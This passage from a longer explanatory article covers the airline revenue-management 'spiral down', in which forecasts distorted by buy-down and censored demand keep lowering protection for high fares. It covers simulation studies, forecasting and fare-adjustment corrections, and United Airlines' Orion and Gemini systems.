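Eijken also tried a much smaller low fare, for which the best policy is to protect all 100 seats. The normal and exponential forecasts then raised protection, as expected from the fare-ratio thresholds, but the empirical distribution still lowered it. The count averages only 75 at full protection, so a forecast that matches the counts has to lower protection. The normal forecast would also have lowered it if the standard deviation had been correct, unless the low fare was less than about 0.2 percent of the high one. The thresholds assume that the count equals the protection level on average, which is true on this flight only when protection is near 50 seats.

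### The MIT simulator

Researchers at MIT use a much more detailed program, the Passenger Origin Destination Simulator (PODS), which Craig Hopperstad developed at Boeing. *Optimization of mixed fare structures* (Fiig, Isler and colleagues, 2010) describes its two separate parts. One generates passengers, who choose among the flights and fares on offer. The other is the airlines' software, which forecasts demand and limits the number of cheap seats. The software has no information about demand except the record of earlier simulated bookings, so it can fall into the same loop as a real system.

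Each passenger has a randomly drawn maximum price. According to Belobaba (2006), in *Pricing Challenges*, the share of a group that will pay at least $f$ is

$$\min\left[1,\; \exp\left(-\ln 2 \cdot \frac{f-b}{(m-1)\,b}\right)\right],$$

where everyone in the group will pay the base fare $b$ and half will pay $m$ times as much. The base is the lowest fare for leisure travellers and 2.5 times the lowest fare for business travellers. If the lowest fare is 100 and $m$ is 1.2, for example, half of leisure travellers would pay 120 and about 18 percent would pay 150.

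Passengers rule out any fare above their maximum. They then increase each remaining fare by a cost for each restriction on the ticket, such as a required Saturday-night stay, and buy the ticket with the lowest total. The modellers tuned these costs so that the average business traveller prefers the full fare to every discount. In Belobaba's example, the full fare is 350 and the lowest is 100, so this traveller must value avoiding the cheapest ticket's restrictions at more than 250.

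### Removing the restrictions

In the early 2000s, many airlines dropped fare restrictions to compete with low-cost rivals. Belobaba used PODS to estimate the effect on two airlines competing in one market, with six fares from 125 to 425. Both airlines set protection levels with EMSRb, which extends Littlewood's rule to more than two fares. In the base case, every discount fare requires booking 3 to 21 days ahead, and the four cheapest fares also require a Saturday-night stay. Most discount fares carry a change fee, and the two cheapest are non-refundable.

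The last column of the table compares revenue under EMSRb with revenue from selling seats first come, first served.

| Restrictions | Change in revenue | Average load | Gain from EMSRb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 81.6 | 8.2% |
| All except advance purchase | −0.5% | 87.8 | 9.9% |
| All except Saturday night | −16.8% | 79.8 | 11.8% |
| Advance purchase only | −29.6% | 82.7 | 6.7% |
| None | −45% | 88.1 | 0.1% |

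The Saturday-night rule is worth much more than advance purchase because many business travellers can book early but won't stay the weekend. Similarly, according to lecture slides from MIT, the rule lets an airline leave its cheapest fares open without losing those customers.

Without any restrictions, an airline that sells tickets first-come, first-served sells every one at 125, because nobody has a reason to pay more. EMSRb earned only 0.1 percent more, so its forecasts had become practically useless. The planes were fuller than before, but the average fare had roughly halved. Advance purchase rules prevent a complete collapse because somebody who books two days before departure can't get a discount, however low the forecast of full-fare demand.

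Dar (2006) explains in *Modelling the Performance of Revenue Management Systems in Different Competitive Environments* that the standard forecaster in these studies is a moving average. High-fare bookings from before the change therefore eventually drop out of the forecast. But on Eijken's flight with fifty customers, the airline keeps every record, and old bookings hold protection above zero for 1,024 flights.

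### How much of the loss comes from the loop

Belobaba later used the same results in *Airline Revenue Management* to illustrate the spiral. But an airline would lose money by dropping its restrictions even if it knew its customers perfectly, because it could no longer sell cheap seats to leisure travellers while charging business travellers more.

An example from Fiig and colleagues separates the two losses. A plane has 100 seats, and 140 people want to fly. The most each person will pay is one of six fares, which range from 200 to 1,200. If restrictions stop people from buying fares below their maximum, the airline fills the plane from the highest fare down and earns about 81,400. Without restrictions, everybody pays the lowest fare on sale. The airline then earns the most by closing every fare below 600, which brings in 46,100 and leaves 23 seats empty. If bad forecasts lead it to sell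 every seat at 200, it earns 20,000.

Weaker segmentation costs this airline 43 percent of its original revenue, and a complete spiral costs another 32 percent. The example has no randomness, and its fares are further apart than those in Belobaba's market.

Results from PODS itself suggest that the loop causes a smaller share of the loss. On a network where two airlines competed without fare restrictions, Fiig and colleagues found that one airline earned 10 percent more when its forecasts accounted for buy-down, and 20 percent more when its seat allocation did too. If the same gains applied in Belobaba's market, the 45 percent loss would shrink to about 39 or 34 percent, so the loop would account for between an eighth and a quarter of the original loss. This estimate is rough because the two simulations use different routes and fares. Cléaz-Savoyen (2005), in *Airline revenue management methods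 for less restricted fare structures*, also describes such methods as recovering only part of the loss.

Revenue losses from price cuts can also look like a spiral. Belobaba (2004), in *Research Highlights*, reports a simulation in which revenue fell 15 percent after the airline dropped the Saturday-night rule from all but its cheapest fare and cut its top fare from 625 to 450. About 20 passengers per flight had been paying 625, so the price cut would have cost some 3,500 per flight even if all of them had kept buying the top fare. The net loss implied by the reported passenger numbers was smaller, about 3,200. Buy-down did occur, since sales at the top fare fell from 20.2 to 16.6 per flight despite the lower price. But the gain from booking controls rose from 5 percent to over 8 percent, so the forecasts were still useful.

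### Results under other assumptions

Another MIT thesis, *Airline revenue management under alternative fare structures*, found a much smaller effect. Removing all restrictions reduced revenue by at most 20 percent, and booking controls still earned up to 17 percent more than first come, first served. Belobaba's corresponding figures are 45 percent and 0.1 percent. The results differ too much for either set to serve as an estimate for airlines in general.

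Dar simulated a network with simplified fares and put the loss at about 16 percent. Better forecasts recovered only about 2 percent of revenue there. Systems that forecast by flight underestimated demand for expensive tickets, as in the usual spiral, while systems that forecast by complete itinerary overestimated that demand and turned away too many low-fare customers.

Competition makes the spiral worse in PODS. When Fiig and colleagues simulated a single airline with standard forecasts, adding a change fee and a no-refund rule to its cheaper tickets raised revenue by 8.7 percent compared with having no restrictions. With two competing airlines, the same rules made almost no difference. The lowest fare was more often open on at least one airline, and most passengers would rather accept the restrictions than pay much more for an unrestricted ticket. An airline's forecast therefore depends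 on its rival's protection levels as well as its own. A rival that protects too few seats for high-fare passengers can take away the high-fare bookings that would have kept the airline's forecast up.

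## Corrections to booking systems and how well they work

Researchers have proved that some corrections for censored demand lead an airline to the best protection level. Evidence that corrections for buy-down work comes mostly from simulations. A correction for censored demand can't replace one for buy-down, since it has no effect in Eijken's example of a flight with fifty customers.

### A rule that watches for sell-outs

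In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization* (2000), van Ryzin and McGill propose a rule that needs no demand forecast. After each flight, the airline checks whether high-fare customers filled the protected seats. It raises the protection level a little if they did and lowers it if they didn't.

This rule's steps have the same ratio as those in Kleywegt and colleagues' simulation. But when high-fare sales exactly equal the protection level, this rule raises the level, while the algorithm in that simulation lowered it. Censoring does no harm here because the airline needs to know only that the seats sold out, not how many people it turned away.

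Van Ryzin and McGill prove that their rule's protection levels converge to the optimal levels, but the proof assumes that demand for each fare is independent of which other fares are on sale. Suppose instead that every customer buys the low fare when it is available and pays the high fare otherwise. With sixty customers for sixty seats, an airline that protects 20 seats sells all 20 at the high fare every time. A forecast built from sales would leave the protection level at 20, but the rule raises it to 60, which is correct. With fifty customers, ten of the protected seats stay empty on every flight, and the rule lowers protection to zero.

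### Spreading out the missing demand

*A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy* (Eren and Maglaras, 2010) keeps the forecast but changes how it treats sell-outs. If an airline protects 50 seats and sells them all, it knows only that demand was at least 50. The method picks the highest-entropy (most spread-out) demand distribution consistent with the airline's records.

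Suppose an airline sells seats at fares of 400 and 100, and high-fare demand never exceeds 79. It protects 50 seats for high-fare customers on each of ten flights. Fewer than 50 high-fare customers come on six of the flights, and the protected seats sell out on the other four. If the airline treats sales as demand, it protects 50 seats again. The maximum-entropy forecast spreads the four sell-outs evenly over the thirty possible levels of demand from 50 to 79, so the airline protects 61 seats.

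Eren and Maglaras prove that protection converges to the best level with probability one. They assume that high-fare demand has a fixed distribution whatever the airline does, that low-fare customers always fill the seats open to them, and that every demand value up to the best level has at least some minimum probability. The forecast becomes correct for all values below the best level. It may stay wrong above that level, but this doesn't affect the decision.

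An airline that protects 50 seats and sells them all can't tell whether demand was exactly 50 or higher, so it could end up protecting one seat too few. The method therefore has the airline protect one extra seat on some randomly chosen flights.

In Eren and Maglaras's example, high-fare demand is spread evenly between 50 and 80, and the low fare is half the high one. Protection based on raw sales spiralled down, while the maximum-entropy version reached the right level almost as fast as an airline that could see all of its demand. They cite earlier work showing that many simpler unconstraining methods fail this test. They also credit Huh and colleagues with a similar proof for stock-keeping, based on the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early.

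Eren and Maglaras extend the method to customers who buy up, meaning that they pay the high fare when the low one is closed. They illustrate this version numerically but offer no proof for it. It assumes that the airline knows how likely a refused customer is to buy up and can tell these customers from others who pay the high fare, though an airline with a buy-down problem usually has neither piece of information.

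The extension also appears to target the wrong protection level. Apart from what looks like a misprint, its formula applies Littlewood's rule to the total number of high-fare customers and buy-ups. This leaves out the fact that protecting one more seat also turns away one more low-fare customer, who may then buy up.

In one of their examples, the low fare is half the high fare, and 70 percent of customers refused the low fare buy the high fare instead. Each refusal brings in 0.7 of a high fare on average, compared with 0.5 from selling the cheap ticket. The plane has 200 seats and would seldom fill at the high fare, so the airline should close the low fare completely. The formula reserves only about 103 seats for the high fare, and the airline would earn roughly 16 percent less than if it closed the low fare.

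### A shop that keeps running out

*Censored Data Forecasting* tests a correction of this kind in a simulated shop that restocks every day for a year. The shop sets a target for the share of days it gets through without running out, then uses its forecast to order enough stock to meet that target.

The ordinary forecast uses exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent days more weight, and treats sales as demand. The corrected forecast uses a Tobit model, which treats sales on a sold-out day as a lower limit on demand.

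| Target share of days without a stockout | Achieved, ordinary smoothing | Achieved, Tobit version |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50.9% | 75.1% |
| 90% | 76.0% | 85.4% |
| 95% | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 98.6% |

At the 80 percent target, the Tobit version cut lost sales from 3,522 units to 639 but raised unsold stock from 1,596 units to 2,914. A third version used hourly sales, which show when the stock ran out. It cut lost sales to 393 units and left less unsold stock than the daily Tobit version.

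The spiral is worst at the lowest target because a shop that plans to run out more often fails to record more of its demand. Airlines can be in a much worse position. With fares of 1 and 0.7, Littlewood's rule protects so few seats that they should sell out on 70 percent of flights, while the shop with the lowest target plans to run out on only 20 percent of days.

The Tobit model's advantage depends on knowing which days were sold out. The test also used simulated demand, and the paper calls for trials with real company data.

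### Forecasting what people would have paid

To correct for buy-down, an airline has to estimate how many of its low-fare customers would have paid more. Slides by Belobaba describe a method called Q-forecasting, which uses sell-up rates. A sell-up rate is the share of people willing to pay the lowest fare who would also pay a given higher one.

Suppose the lowest fare is 100, and 30 people buy at 200 while every cheaper fare is closed. If the airline believes the sell-up rate to 200 is one half, meaning that half the people who would buy at 100 would also pay 200, it divides 30 by one half and concludes that 60 people would have bought at 100. If it believes a fifth of those 60 would pay 400, it forecasts 12 customers at that fare.

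Q-forecasting assumes that everyone buys the cheapest ticket on sale. Hybrid forecasting uses Q-forecasting only for passengers who do this, and forecasts demand from the rest using past sales in each fare class. These other passengers want a particular kind of ticket, such as one they can change, and would buy it even if a cheaper one were available.

In Belobaba's simulation, hybrid forecasting lowered the load factor, the share of seats filled, from 86.7 to 83.7 percent. The airline sold fewer tickets in the lowest class, so its average fare rose, and that fare had to rise by at least 3.6 percent to make up for the lost passengers. A manager who judged the system by load factor would think it had become worse.

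A correct forecast stops the spiral on Eijken's flight but doesn't bring revenue back to its maximum. With the correct sell-up rate of one, the airline forecasts 50 high-fare customers every time and protects 50 seats. Revenue stays at 17,000 instead of 20,000 because Littlewood's rule still doesn't account for buy-down.

### Adjusting the fares

Fare adjustment deals with this remaining problem by changing the fares the seat-allocation software uses. It reduces each fare by the revenue the airline would lose to buy-down if it put that fare on sale. Customers still see the normal prices.

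Laasri and Revol (2018), in *Optimisation de la recette dans le cas d'une demande dépendante*, give a small example. Thirty-one people would pay 1,200 for a ticket, and another eleven would pay 1,000. Opening the 1,000 fare brings in 11,000 from the new customers, but the first 31 now save 200 each, which costs the airline 6,200. The net gain is 4,800, or about 436 per new customer. (The paper prints 454.5, but its own totals give 436.) In general, the adjusted fare is

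$$f'_k = \frac{R_k - R_{k-1}}{Q_k - Q_{k-1}},$$

where $Q_k$ is the number of people who buy when fare $k$ is the cheapest on sale, and $R_k$ is the revenue from them. A customer who wants a different product at 800 is therefore worth more than one who would pay 1,000 here. Ordinary software would rank them the other way round.

Belobaba applies the same idea to a plane with 100 seats and six fare classes. A booking limit is the most seats that a class and all cheaper classes may take together.

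| Class | Expected demand | Fare | Booking limit | Adjusted fare | New booking limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 350 | 100 | 350.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 13 | 225 | 87 | 193.49 | 84 |
| 3 | 16 | 190 | 76 | 128.20 | 71 |
| 4 | 20 | 160 | 60 | 96.13 | 54 |
| 5 | 30 | 110 | 36 | 54.42 | 28 |
| 6 | 38 | 90 | 5 | 21.66 | −13 |

The demand forecasts are the same before and after the adjustment. Before it, the lowest fare, in class 6, is 48 percent of the average fare in the five higher classes, and EMSRb protects 95 seats for those classes. Afterwards the lowest fare is 15 percent of that average, and the number of protected seats rises to 113. This is more than the plane has, so class 6 closes.

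Belobaba reports that a simulated airline earned 3.86 percent more than with standard methods when it combined hybrid forecasting, fare adjustment and network control. Network control values each seat by its use across all connecting routes, so it doesn't correct for buy-down, and by itself it raised revenue by 1.89 percent. The two buy-down corrections, hybrid forecasting and fare adjustment, therefore added about 1.9 percent on top of that. Most of this gain came from hybrid forecasting, since network control and hybrid forecasting without fare adjustment raised revenue by 3.43 percent.

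These gains are much smaller than the 10 to 20 percent that Fiig and colleagues found without fare restrictions. Belobaba's fares still have some restrictions, so there is less buy-down to correct.

Laasri and Revol report much larger gains. They simulated EMSRb with and without adjusted fares, using demand estimates from Air France for five kinds of flight, and found that the adjustment raised revenue by 44 to 83 percent. But neither version updated its forecasts, so none of the gain comes from stopping a spiral. Ordinary EMSRb also left these planes unusually empty, with as few as 70 of 180 seats sold, whereas a spiral fills planes with passengers on cheap tickets.

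Fare adjustment works well only when the demand estimates behind it are accurate. When the airline in Laasri and Revol's study expected high demand for a flight but demand was low, it sold 19 seats on average and earned 8,268. With accurate estimates, it would have earned 18,551.

### Allowing for diversion

Belobaba and Weatherford had built sell-up into seat allocation earlier, in a rule that allows for what they call diversion, meaning that customers who can't get a cheap ticket buy a more expensive one. Suppose a refused low-fare customer pays the high fare with probability $s$. The airline should refuse the customer if

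$$s\,p_1 + (1-s)\,p_1 P(D_1 \ge x) > p_2.$$

The first term is the chance that this customer buys up, and the second is the chance that the customer leaves but somebody else takes the seat at the high fare. For continuous demand, the protection level $L$ satisfies

$$P(D_1 > L) = \frac{p_2 - s\,p_1}{(1-s)\,p_1}.$$

If $s$ is zero, this is Littlewood's rule. If $s$ is at least $p_2/p_1$, the airline should close the low fare.

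Eijken tested the rule on the earlier simulated flight with fares of 1 and 0.7. With $s$ set to 0.5, protection still spiralled down under all three forecasting methods. At 0.6 the decline was weaker. At 0.7 protection stayed almost constant with the empirical distribution and rose with the normal forecast. Eijken concludes that the rule helps but does not completely solve the problem.

The diversion rule may be better than these results suggest. With $s$ at 0.5, the normal forecast did even worse than under Littlewood's rule, which should be impossible because the diversion rule always protects at least as many seats given the same forecast. If the airline uses the correct spread for its normal forecast, the expected counts on this flight imply that protection settles near 54 seats with $s$ at 0.5 and near 62 with $s$ at 0.6, compared with a best level of about 58.

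In the same calculation, raising $s$ from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the advice from protecting 62 seats to closing the low fare. On the flight with fifty customers and fares of 400 and 100, however, any estimate of at least 0.25 leads the airline to close the low fare. A rough estimate is therefore good enough when the fares are far apart and most customers are flexible.

### Learning from closed fares

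All of these corrections for buy-down need sell-up rates, and an airline sees sell-up only when a cheaper fare is closed. Belobaba says that estimating willingness to pay is the biggest challenge for research and development, and that the new methods need an estimate for each flight at each stage of the booking period.

The booking system decides when fares close, which biases the data. It tends to close cheap fares on busy flights and shortly before departure, when more customers are business travellers. Suppose 80 percent of late customers would buy up, meaning they would pay the high fare if the low one were closed, but only 20 percent of early customers would. An airline that closes its low fare only near departure will measure a buy-up rate of 80 percent. With fares of 400 and 200, it would then close the low fare to early customers too, and earn an average of 80 from each instead of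 200.

Estimating separate rates for early and late customers removes this error, but the airline then has no data at all on early customers.

Airlines can also correct an overestimate of sell-up more easily than an underestimate. An airline that overestimates sell-up closes cheap fares too often, sells fewer expensive tickets than expected, and can revise its estimate. If it underestimates sell-up, it leaves cheap fares open and collects no evidence that the estimate is too low, as on Eijken's flight once protection has fallen to ten seats.

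Even a booking system that works well has few observations for estimating sell-up rates. Boyer (2010), in *Statistical Methods for Forecasting and Estimating Passenger Willingness-to-Pay in Airline Revenue Management*, found that data from a single route are often too sparse, while an estimate for the whole network is too general. Boyer grouped routes with similar sell-up rates, which gave each group enough observations and raised revenue in simulations. Hybrid forecasting also closed low fares more often in the simulations, so it both protects revenue and produces more of the data needed for its estimates.

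Talluri and van Ryzin take a more general approach with a discrete choice model, which gives the probability of each purchase as a function of all the fares on offer. They also show how to estimate it when the airline can't see the customers who bought nothing. But an airline that nearly always offers the same fares still has little information about how people would respond to others.

*Dynamic Assortment Selection and Pricing with Censored Preference Feedback* (2025) studies customers who rule out everything priced above their willingness to pay, then choose among what remains. The seller sees the final choice but not which products the customer ruled out. Pricing methods designed for ordinary choice models don't work properly in this setting.

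### What a deliberate closure costs

An airline can get better data by closing a low fare on randomly chosen flights. Eijken writes that Belobaba and Weatherford mention airlines sometimes estimating sell-up this way. As with random price shocks, the randomness matters because it keeps the closures unrelated to how busy a flight is.

Suppose a flight has sixty seats, fares of 400 and 100, and about fifty customers who would all buy at 100. Refusing to sell a customer the low fare costs the airline $100 - 400s$ on average, where $s$ is the probability that the customer buys at 400 instead.

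| True sell-up rate | Effect on revenue of closing the low fare for one flight |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5,000 |
| 0.2 | −1,000 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +5,000 |
| 1 | +15,000 |

The experiment therefore makes money on a flight that has already spiralled down. It is expensive only when very few people would buy a higher fare, and a single flight with almost no sales is enough to show that.

The hard cases are those near the break-even rate of 0.25, where each closure costs little. To distinguish a rate of 0.2 from 0.25, the airline could compare sales on closed flights with sales on open ones. If customer numbers follow a Poisson distribution, it would need about eight flights of each kind for the difference to be twice the standard error. This would cost around 8,000 in total, less than the revenue from two flights.

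A real test would be harder to interpret. Some refused customers would buy seats on the airline's next flight, so results from the closed flight alone would make sell-up look less profitable than it is. Others would go to a rival, and how many did so would depend on the rival's fares that day.

The small experiment in Eren and Maglaras's method, protecting one extra seat, costs less than a full closure but provides much less information. It shows whether one more high-fare customer came, but almost nothing about how many low-fare customers would have bought a higher fare.

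*The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) considers how long a seller with limited stock should experiment to avoid incomplete learning. It proposes charging a fixed set of test prices at the start, for a number of periods proportional to $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the total number of periods, and then fitting the demand model once. If the constant were one, a seller would test for 100 periods out of 10,000. One round of tests is enough because the paper assumes that demand is linear in price and does not change. An airline whose customers change from year to year would have to repeat the tests.

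### Choice models and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most, can work without an explicit demand forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses it to set prices on a simulated airline network. The software wasn't given the relationship between price and demand, but it earned about as much as a standard policy that was, and 7.9 percent more than another benchmark. However, it learned over repeated simulated selling periods, and a real airline would lose revenue from every bad price the software tried while learning.

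Adding a choice model can speed up learning, but it brings back the risk of misspecification. In *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, Shen and Jaillet (2026) study a hotel that sets room prices but waits up to 14 days to see which guests cancel or change their bookings. Until the outcomes are known, their software uses predictions from a choice model fitted to past data. They use a simulator based on 61,619 hotel bookings to compare it with software that waits for the real outcomes.

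When the choice model was right, the two performed about equally well. Shen and Jaillet then changed the simulated customers so that the model's assumptions no longer held.

| How customers differed from the model | Revenue compared with waiting |
|---|---|
| They switched mainly between similar rooms | −2.3% |
| They formed two groups with different price sensitivity | −1.4% |
| The mix of the two groups changed over time | −2.6% |

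The two groups resemble the business and leisure travellers behind buy-down, so this is a realistic mistake. More bookings wouldn't correct it. Shen and Jaillet prove, for a simpler version of the software, that the remaining error can be as large as a limit set by the choice model's inaccuracy, however long the software learns. But the losses are small compared with those from a spiral, because the hotel doesn't refit the choice model to its own results, so a mistake in the model doesn't grow.

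A model of the right form did not always improve results either. When Shen and Jaillet changed the level of demand or competition but kept the model's assumptions true, the effect on revenue ranged from a 12.4 percent gain to a 9.6 percent loss.

Two companies have tested related systems on real customers. One of them, China Lodging Group, used reinforcement learning to recommend an overall discount and conventional software to turn it into protection levels for five customer segments. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent in five pilot hotels. The policy followed daily changes in demand, but without the convergence guarantees that hold when demand is stable.

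*Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) reports a 23-week randomized experiment at an Asia-Pacific airline on pricing extras sold alongside the ticket. The system groups customers by their characteristics and fits a separate choice model to each group. It raised seat revenue per passenger by 11.3 percent compared with fixed prices, which can't spiral because they don't respond to sales.

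## What airline and hotel records show

After 2000, many airlines removed the restrictions that had kept business travellers from buying cheap fares, but their software kept forecasting demand for each fare as if the restrictions were still in place. The clearest record of the result comes from United Airlines. It shows the forecasting fault in detail, but not how much revenue the feedback loop cost.

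### Fares without fences

Competition from low-cost airlines started the change. Boyer explains that these airlines sold one-way tickets, which eliminated the Saturday-night rule, and kept their highest and lowest fares closer together. Established airlines had been raising their unrestricted fares, and some business travellers had begun staying the weekend to avoid them. Belobaba adds that customers could now search the internet for the lowest fare and had less patience with complicated price lists. The established airlines matched their rivals to protect their market share.

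Belobaba gives two price lists for round trips between Boston and Seattle, one from American Airlines (October 1, 2001) and one from Alaska Airlines (May 1, 2004). They imply the following cheapest coach fares, in dollars.

| Traveller | American, 2001 | Alaska, 2004 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books 21 days ahead, stays over Saturday | 458 | 374 | −18% |
| Books 21 days ahead, stays one weeknight | 2,083 | 374 | −82% |
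| Books 7 days ahead, stays one weeknight | 2,083 | 683 | −67% |
| Books on the day of departure | 2,262 | 929 | −59% |

On American Airlines in 2001, a passenger who booked three weeks ahead but returned by Friday paid four and a half times as much as one who stayed the weekend. On Alaska Airlines in 2004, both kinds of passenger paid $374. These fare lists come from different airlines, so they don't measure how either airline's fares changed.

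The range of fares is also narrower on the second list, where the cheapest coach fare is 40 percent of the most expensive instead of 20 percent. Under Littlewood's rule, an airline with only those two fares would protect seats up to the 0.6 quantile of high-fare demand instead of the 0.8 quantile. Even an airline with perfect forecasts would have protected fewer seats, so a drop in protection in these years isn't by itself evidence of a spiral.

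### Fuller planes and lower yields

An airline's yield is its average revenue for carrying one passenger one mile. Belobaba charts the yields and load factors of the large US network carriers from 1995 to 2006, and argues that when airlines simplify their fares without adjusting their booking systems, their planes are fuller but their yields are lower.

Either a spiral or an ordinary price cut would have that effect. Suppose a Boston-Seattle flight carries 100 people, of whom 20 pay the highest coach fare and 80 pay the lowest. They pay $819 on average at American's 2001 fares and $485 at Alaska's 2004 fares, even though nobody has switched to a cheaper type of ticket. If the 20 also switch to the lowest fare, the average drops to $374. Lower prices account for three-quarters of the total fall, and they would also help fill the plane.

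The industry also had other problems. American's price list dates from three weeks after the September 11 attacks, which reduced demand for flights. Boyer cites losses of over 34 billion dollars at US airlines between 2000 and 2008, but fuel costs per available seat mile also rose, from one to two cents to about five. Neither the yields nor the losses can show how much harm the forecasts did. An airline could measure that harm only if it knew what its passengers bought when the cheap fares were closed, and industry averages don't include this.

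According to Belobaba, airline analysts lost faith in the forecasts and went back to hand-written rules for opening and closing fares. As they got used to the rules, they became less willing to try new software. By 2008, many airlines still hadn't adopted any of the corrections for buy-down.

These rules may have been crude, but they could interrupt the loop. If an analyst closes the cheapest fares a week before every departure, the airline finds out who will pay more, even if it had forecast little demand for higher fares.

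### A British airline that saw the problem early

The British airline bmi changed its fares and its method at the same time. Flight International reported that bmi had followed British Airways in dropping the "Sunday rule", which limited cheap fares to people who stayed the weekend, and had then begun to sell European tickets one way, like a budget airline. According to Dennis (2007), both airlines removed minimum stays from the cheaper tickets on most of their European routes.

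*bmi's response to the changing European airline marketplace* (2004) dates the switch to spring 2002 and correctly concludes that without restrictions, fare classes are no longer independent and a flight effectively has only one fare at a time. The airline therefore began asking what price to charge at each point before departure, instead of how many seats to allot to each class. This is evidence that bmi recognized the faulty assumption, but not that it had suffered a spiral.

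Profit at bmi later rose from £2.6 million in 2004 to £10 million in 2005, according to TravelMole's *Tiered pricing sparks bmi profit growth* (2006), which credited tiered pricing and better online booking. The chairman also mentioned cost control. Turnover grew by less than 5 percent. Because several things changed at once and there was no comparison group, nobody could tell how much of the profit increase came from pricing.

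### United's forecast of 1.8 passengers

In 2013, United's chief executive, Jeff Smisek, said the airline's booking system used year-old projections and was "biased" toward accepting low fares early. According to Skift (2013), United had corrected this by using more recent projections. But more recent data don't correct for buy-down, and on Eijken's flight with fifty customers, a shorter memory speeds up the collapse.

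In *Investor Day* (2016), a presentation to shareholders, United described a deeper fault in its forecasting system, Orion. The system dated from 1997 and still treated demand for each fare as independent. United called this assumption "almost never true today" and said that it led to spiral down.

For example, the route from Newark to Indianapolis once had four fares with different conditions, from $154 with three weeks' notice and a Saturday-night stay to $764 with neither. By 2016 it had ten fares, and the top four had identical conditions. Customers almost never paid $526 when they could get the same conditions for $426 or $343.

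The first four columns of this table come from United's figures. The last column multiplies the fare by the number of buyers.

| Lowest fare on sale | Share of the time | Passengers who buy it | Orion's forecast for that fare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 343 | 60% | 19 | 11.4 | 6,517 |
| 426 | 20% | 15 | 3.0 | 6,390 |
| 526 | 15% | 12 | 1.8 | 6,312 |
| 819 | 5% | 7 | 0.4 | 5,733 |

Twelve people would pay 526, but they did so only when it was the lowest fare on sale, which was 15 percent of the time. Orion averaged in zeros for the other 85 percent and forecast 1.8 buyers. Because of that low forecast, it kept the cheaper fares open, so United rarely offered 526 as its lowest fare.

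The forecast of 11.4 for the cheapest fare is also too low, but the cause is censored demand, while most of the error at 526 is buy-down. Whenever the cheapest fare was open, 19 people bought it, and the zeros come from the times when it was closed. If United had corrected only for censoring, by leaving out the times when each fare was closed, the forecast for the cheapest fare would have risen from 11.4 to 19, but the forecast for the 526 fare would have risen only from 1.8 to 1.9.

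United also said its analysts couldn't compare Orion's forecasts with actual bookings. The system made nearly 8 million forecasts a day, almost all for less than one passenger. But a comparison would not have exposed this fault, because average sales at 526 really were 1.8.

On a plane with plenty of empty seats, the fault may not have cost United any revenue, because the 343-dollar fare brings in slightly more money than any of the other three. Compared with charging 526 dollars, it attracts seven more passengers and adds 205 dollars in total, or about 29 dollars for each extra seat. United would do better to close the two cheapest fares as soon as anybody else, such as a connecting passenger, would pay more than about 29 dollars each for those seats. If only 12 seats are left, selling them at 343 dollars instead of 526 loses 35 percent of the revenue.

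The figures for true demand may be too high. Airlines tend to close cheap fares on busy flights, so the 12 people who paid 526 on those flights may not be typical of the rest. The figures also cover only one period, so they show how a low forecast keeps itself low but not whether the forecast fell from year to year.

United's analysts manually managed two-thirds of the flights that had any closed fares. Cranky Flier's *United’s Revenue Management Problem* suggests that when a cheap fare was closed, an analyst had probably closed it. If so, Orion's forecasts for the expensive fares stayed above zero partly because analysts kept overruling the system.

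### Doubling a forecast to no effect

United had already found that large changes to its forecasts made little difference. In *4 metrics for measuring airline revenue performance*, Bacon quotes United's president, Scott Kirby, on a test from July 2016, when bookings were strong. United left its forecasts unchanged in one set of markets, doubled its forecasts of local demand in a second, and raised its forecasts of both local and connecting demand by 20 percent in a third. The results of the three groups differed by only 0.2 percent.

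Bacon, an airline veteran turned consultant, finds this hard to explain, since a higher forecast should make the system hold more seats for expensive tickets. One possible reason is the spread of Orion's forecasts, whose standard deviation averaged 11 times their mean, according to the investor presentation. If a forecast with that spread is normally distributed, Littlewood's rule protects no seats when the lower fare is more than about 54 percent of the higher one. Doubling the mean without changing the spread raises that cutoff only to 57 percent. The 426 fare is 81 percent of the 526 fare, so the system would protect no seats for the higher fare either way. This assumes that Orion used normal forecasts. Another possible explanation is that analysts cancelled out the changes by hand.

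The same article describes a related loop on networks with connecting flights. When a system gives seats to connecting passengers, it has fewer left for local passengers. It then records fewer local bookings and sets aside even fewer seats for local passengers next time.

### What the replacement earned

United replaced Orion with Gemini, which forecasts demand for each fare based on which other fares are open. In 2016, the airline expected the first phase to raise revenue per available seat mile by 1 to 2 percent by summer 2018, and later phases to add as much again. It expected the whole program to add $900 million to pre-tax earnings in 2020. Some of that would come from other fixes, such as combining tiny forecasts and storing more than two years of data.

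In United Airlines' *UAL Q4 2018 Earnings Call*, chief commercial officer Andrew Nocella credited the Gemini system with one percentage point of that year's 4.3 percent growth in revenue per seat mile. He said Gemini had exceeded expectations, although one point is the bottom of the range United had given investors. The rollout continued into 2018, which may explain the difference.

Nocella also attributed about a point to better operations and customer service, and about a point to selling a wider range of products and other initiatives. Together, all his estimates add up to three points, while United expected to beat the industry by about two. They could still be right, because United was adding capacity, which usually lowers revenue per seat. But they are United's own estimates of how much each of its projects contributed.

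One of those projects makes the forecasting gain especially hard to isolate. In 2017, United introduced Basic Economy, a cheap ticket that didn't allow flight changes or full-size carry-on bags for most passengers. Aviation Strategy's *United* (2016) reports that most companies had stopped their employees from booking Delta's version, and that JP Morgan analysts said the product was effectively a "corporate fare increase". United was therefore bringing back restrictions that prevent buy-down while also replacing forecasts that ignored buy-down. Either change would make more business travellers pay higher fares.

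### Looking for a gain of 2 percent

To find out what a new system earned, an airline has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what it would have earned over the same months with the old system. Airlines often use last year's revenue or revenue from a similar route, but both are poor estimates. In *Assessing the Impact*, the Air Canada study, last year's revenue was off by 7 to 10 percent, which is more than the 1 to 3 percent that improvements to booking systems typically earn.

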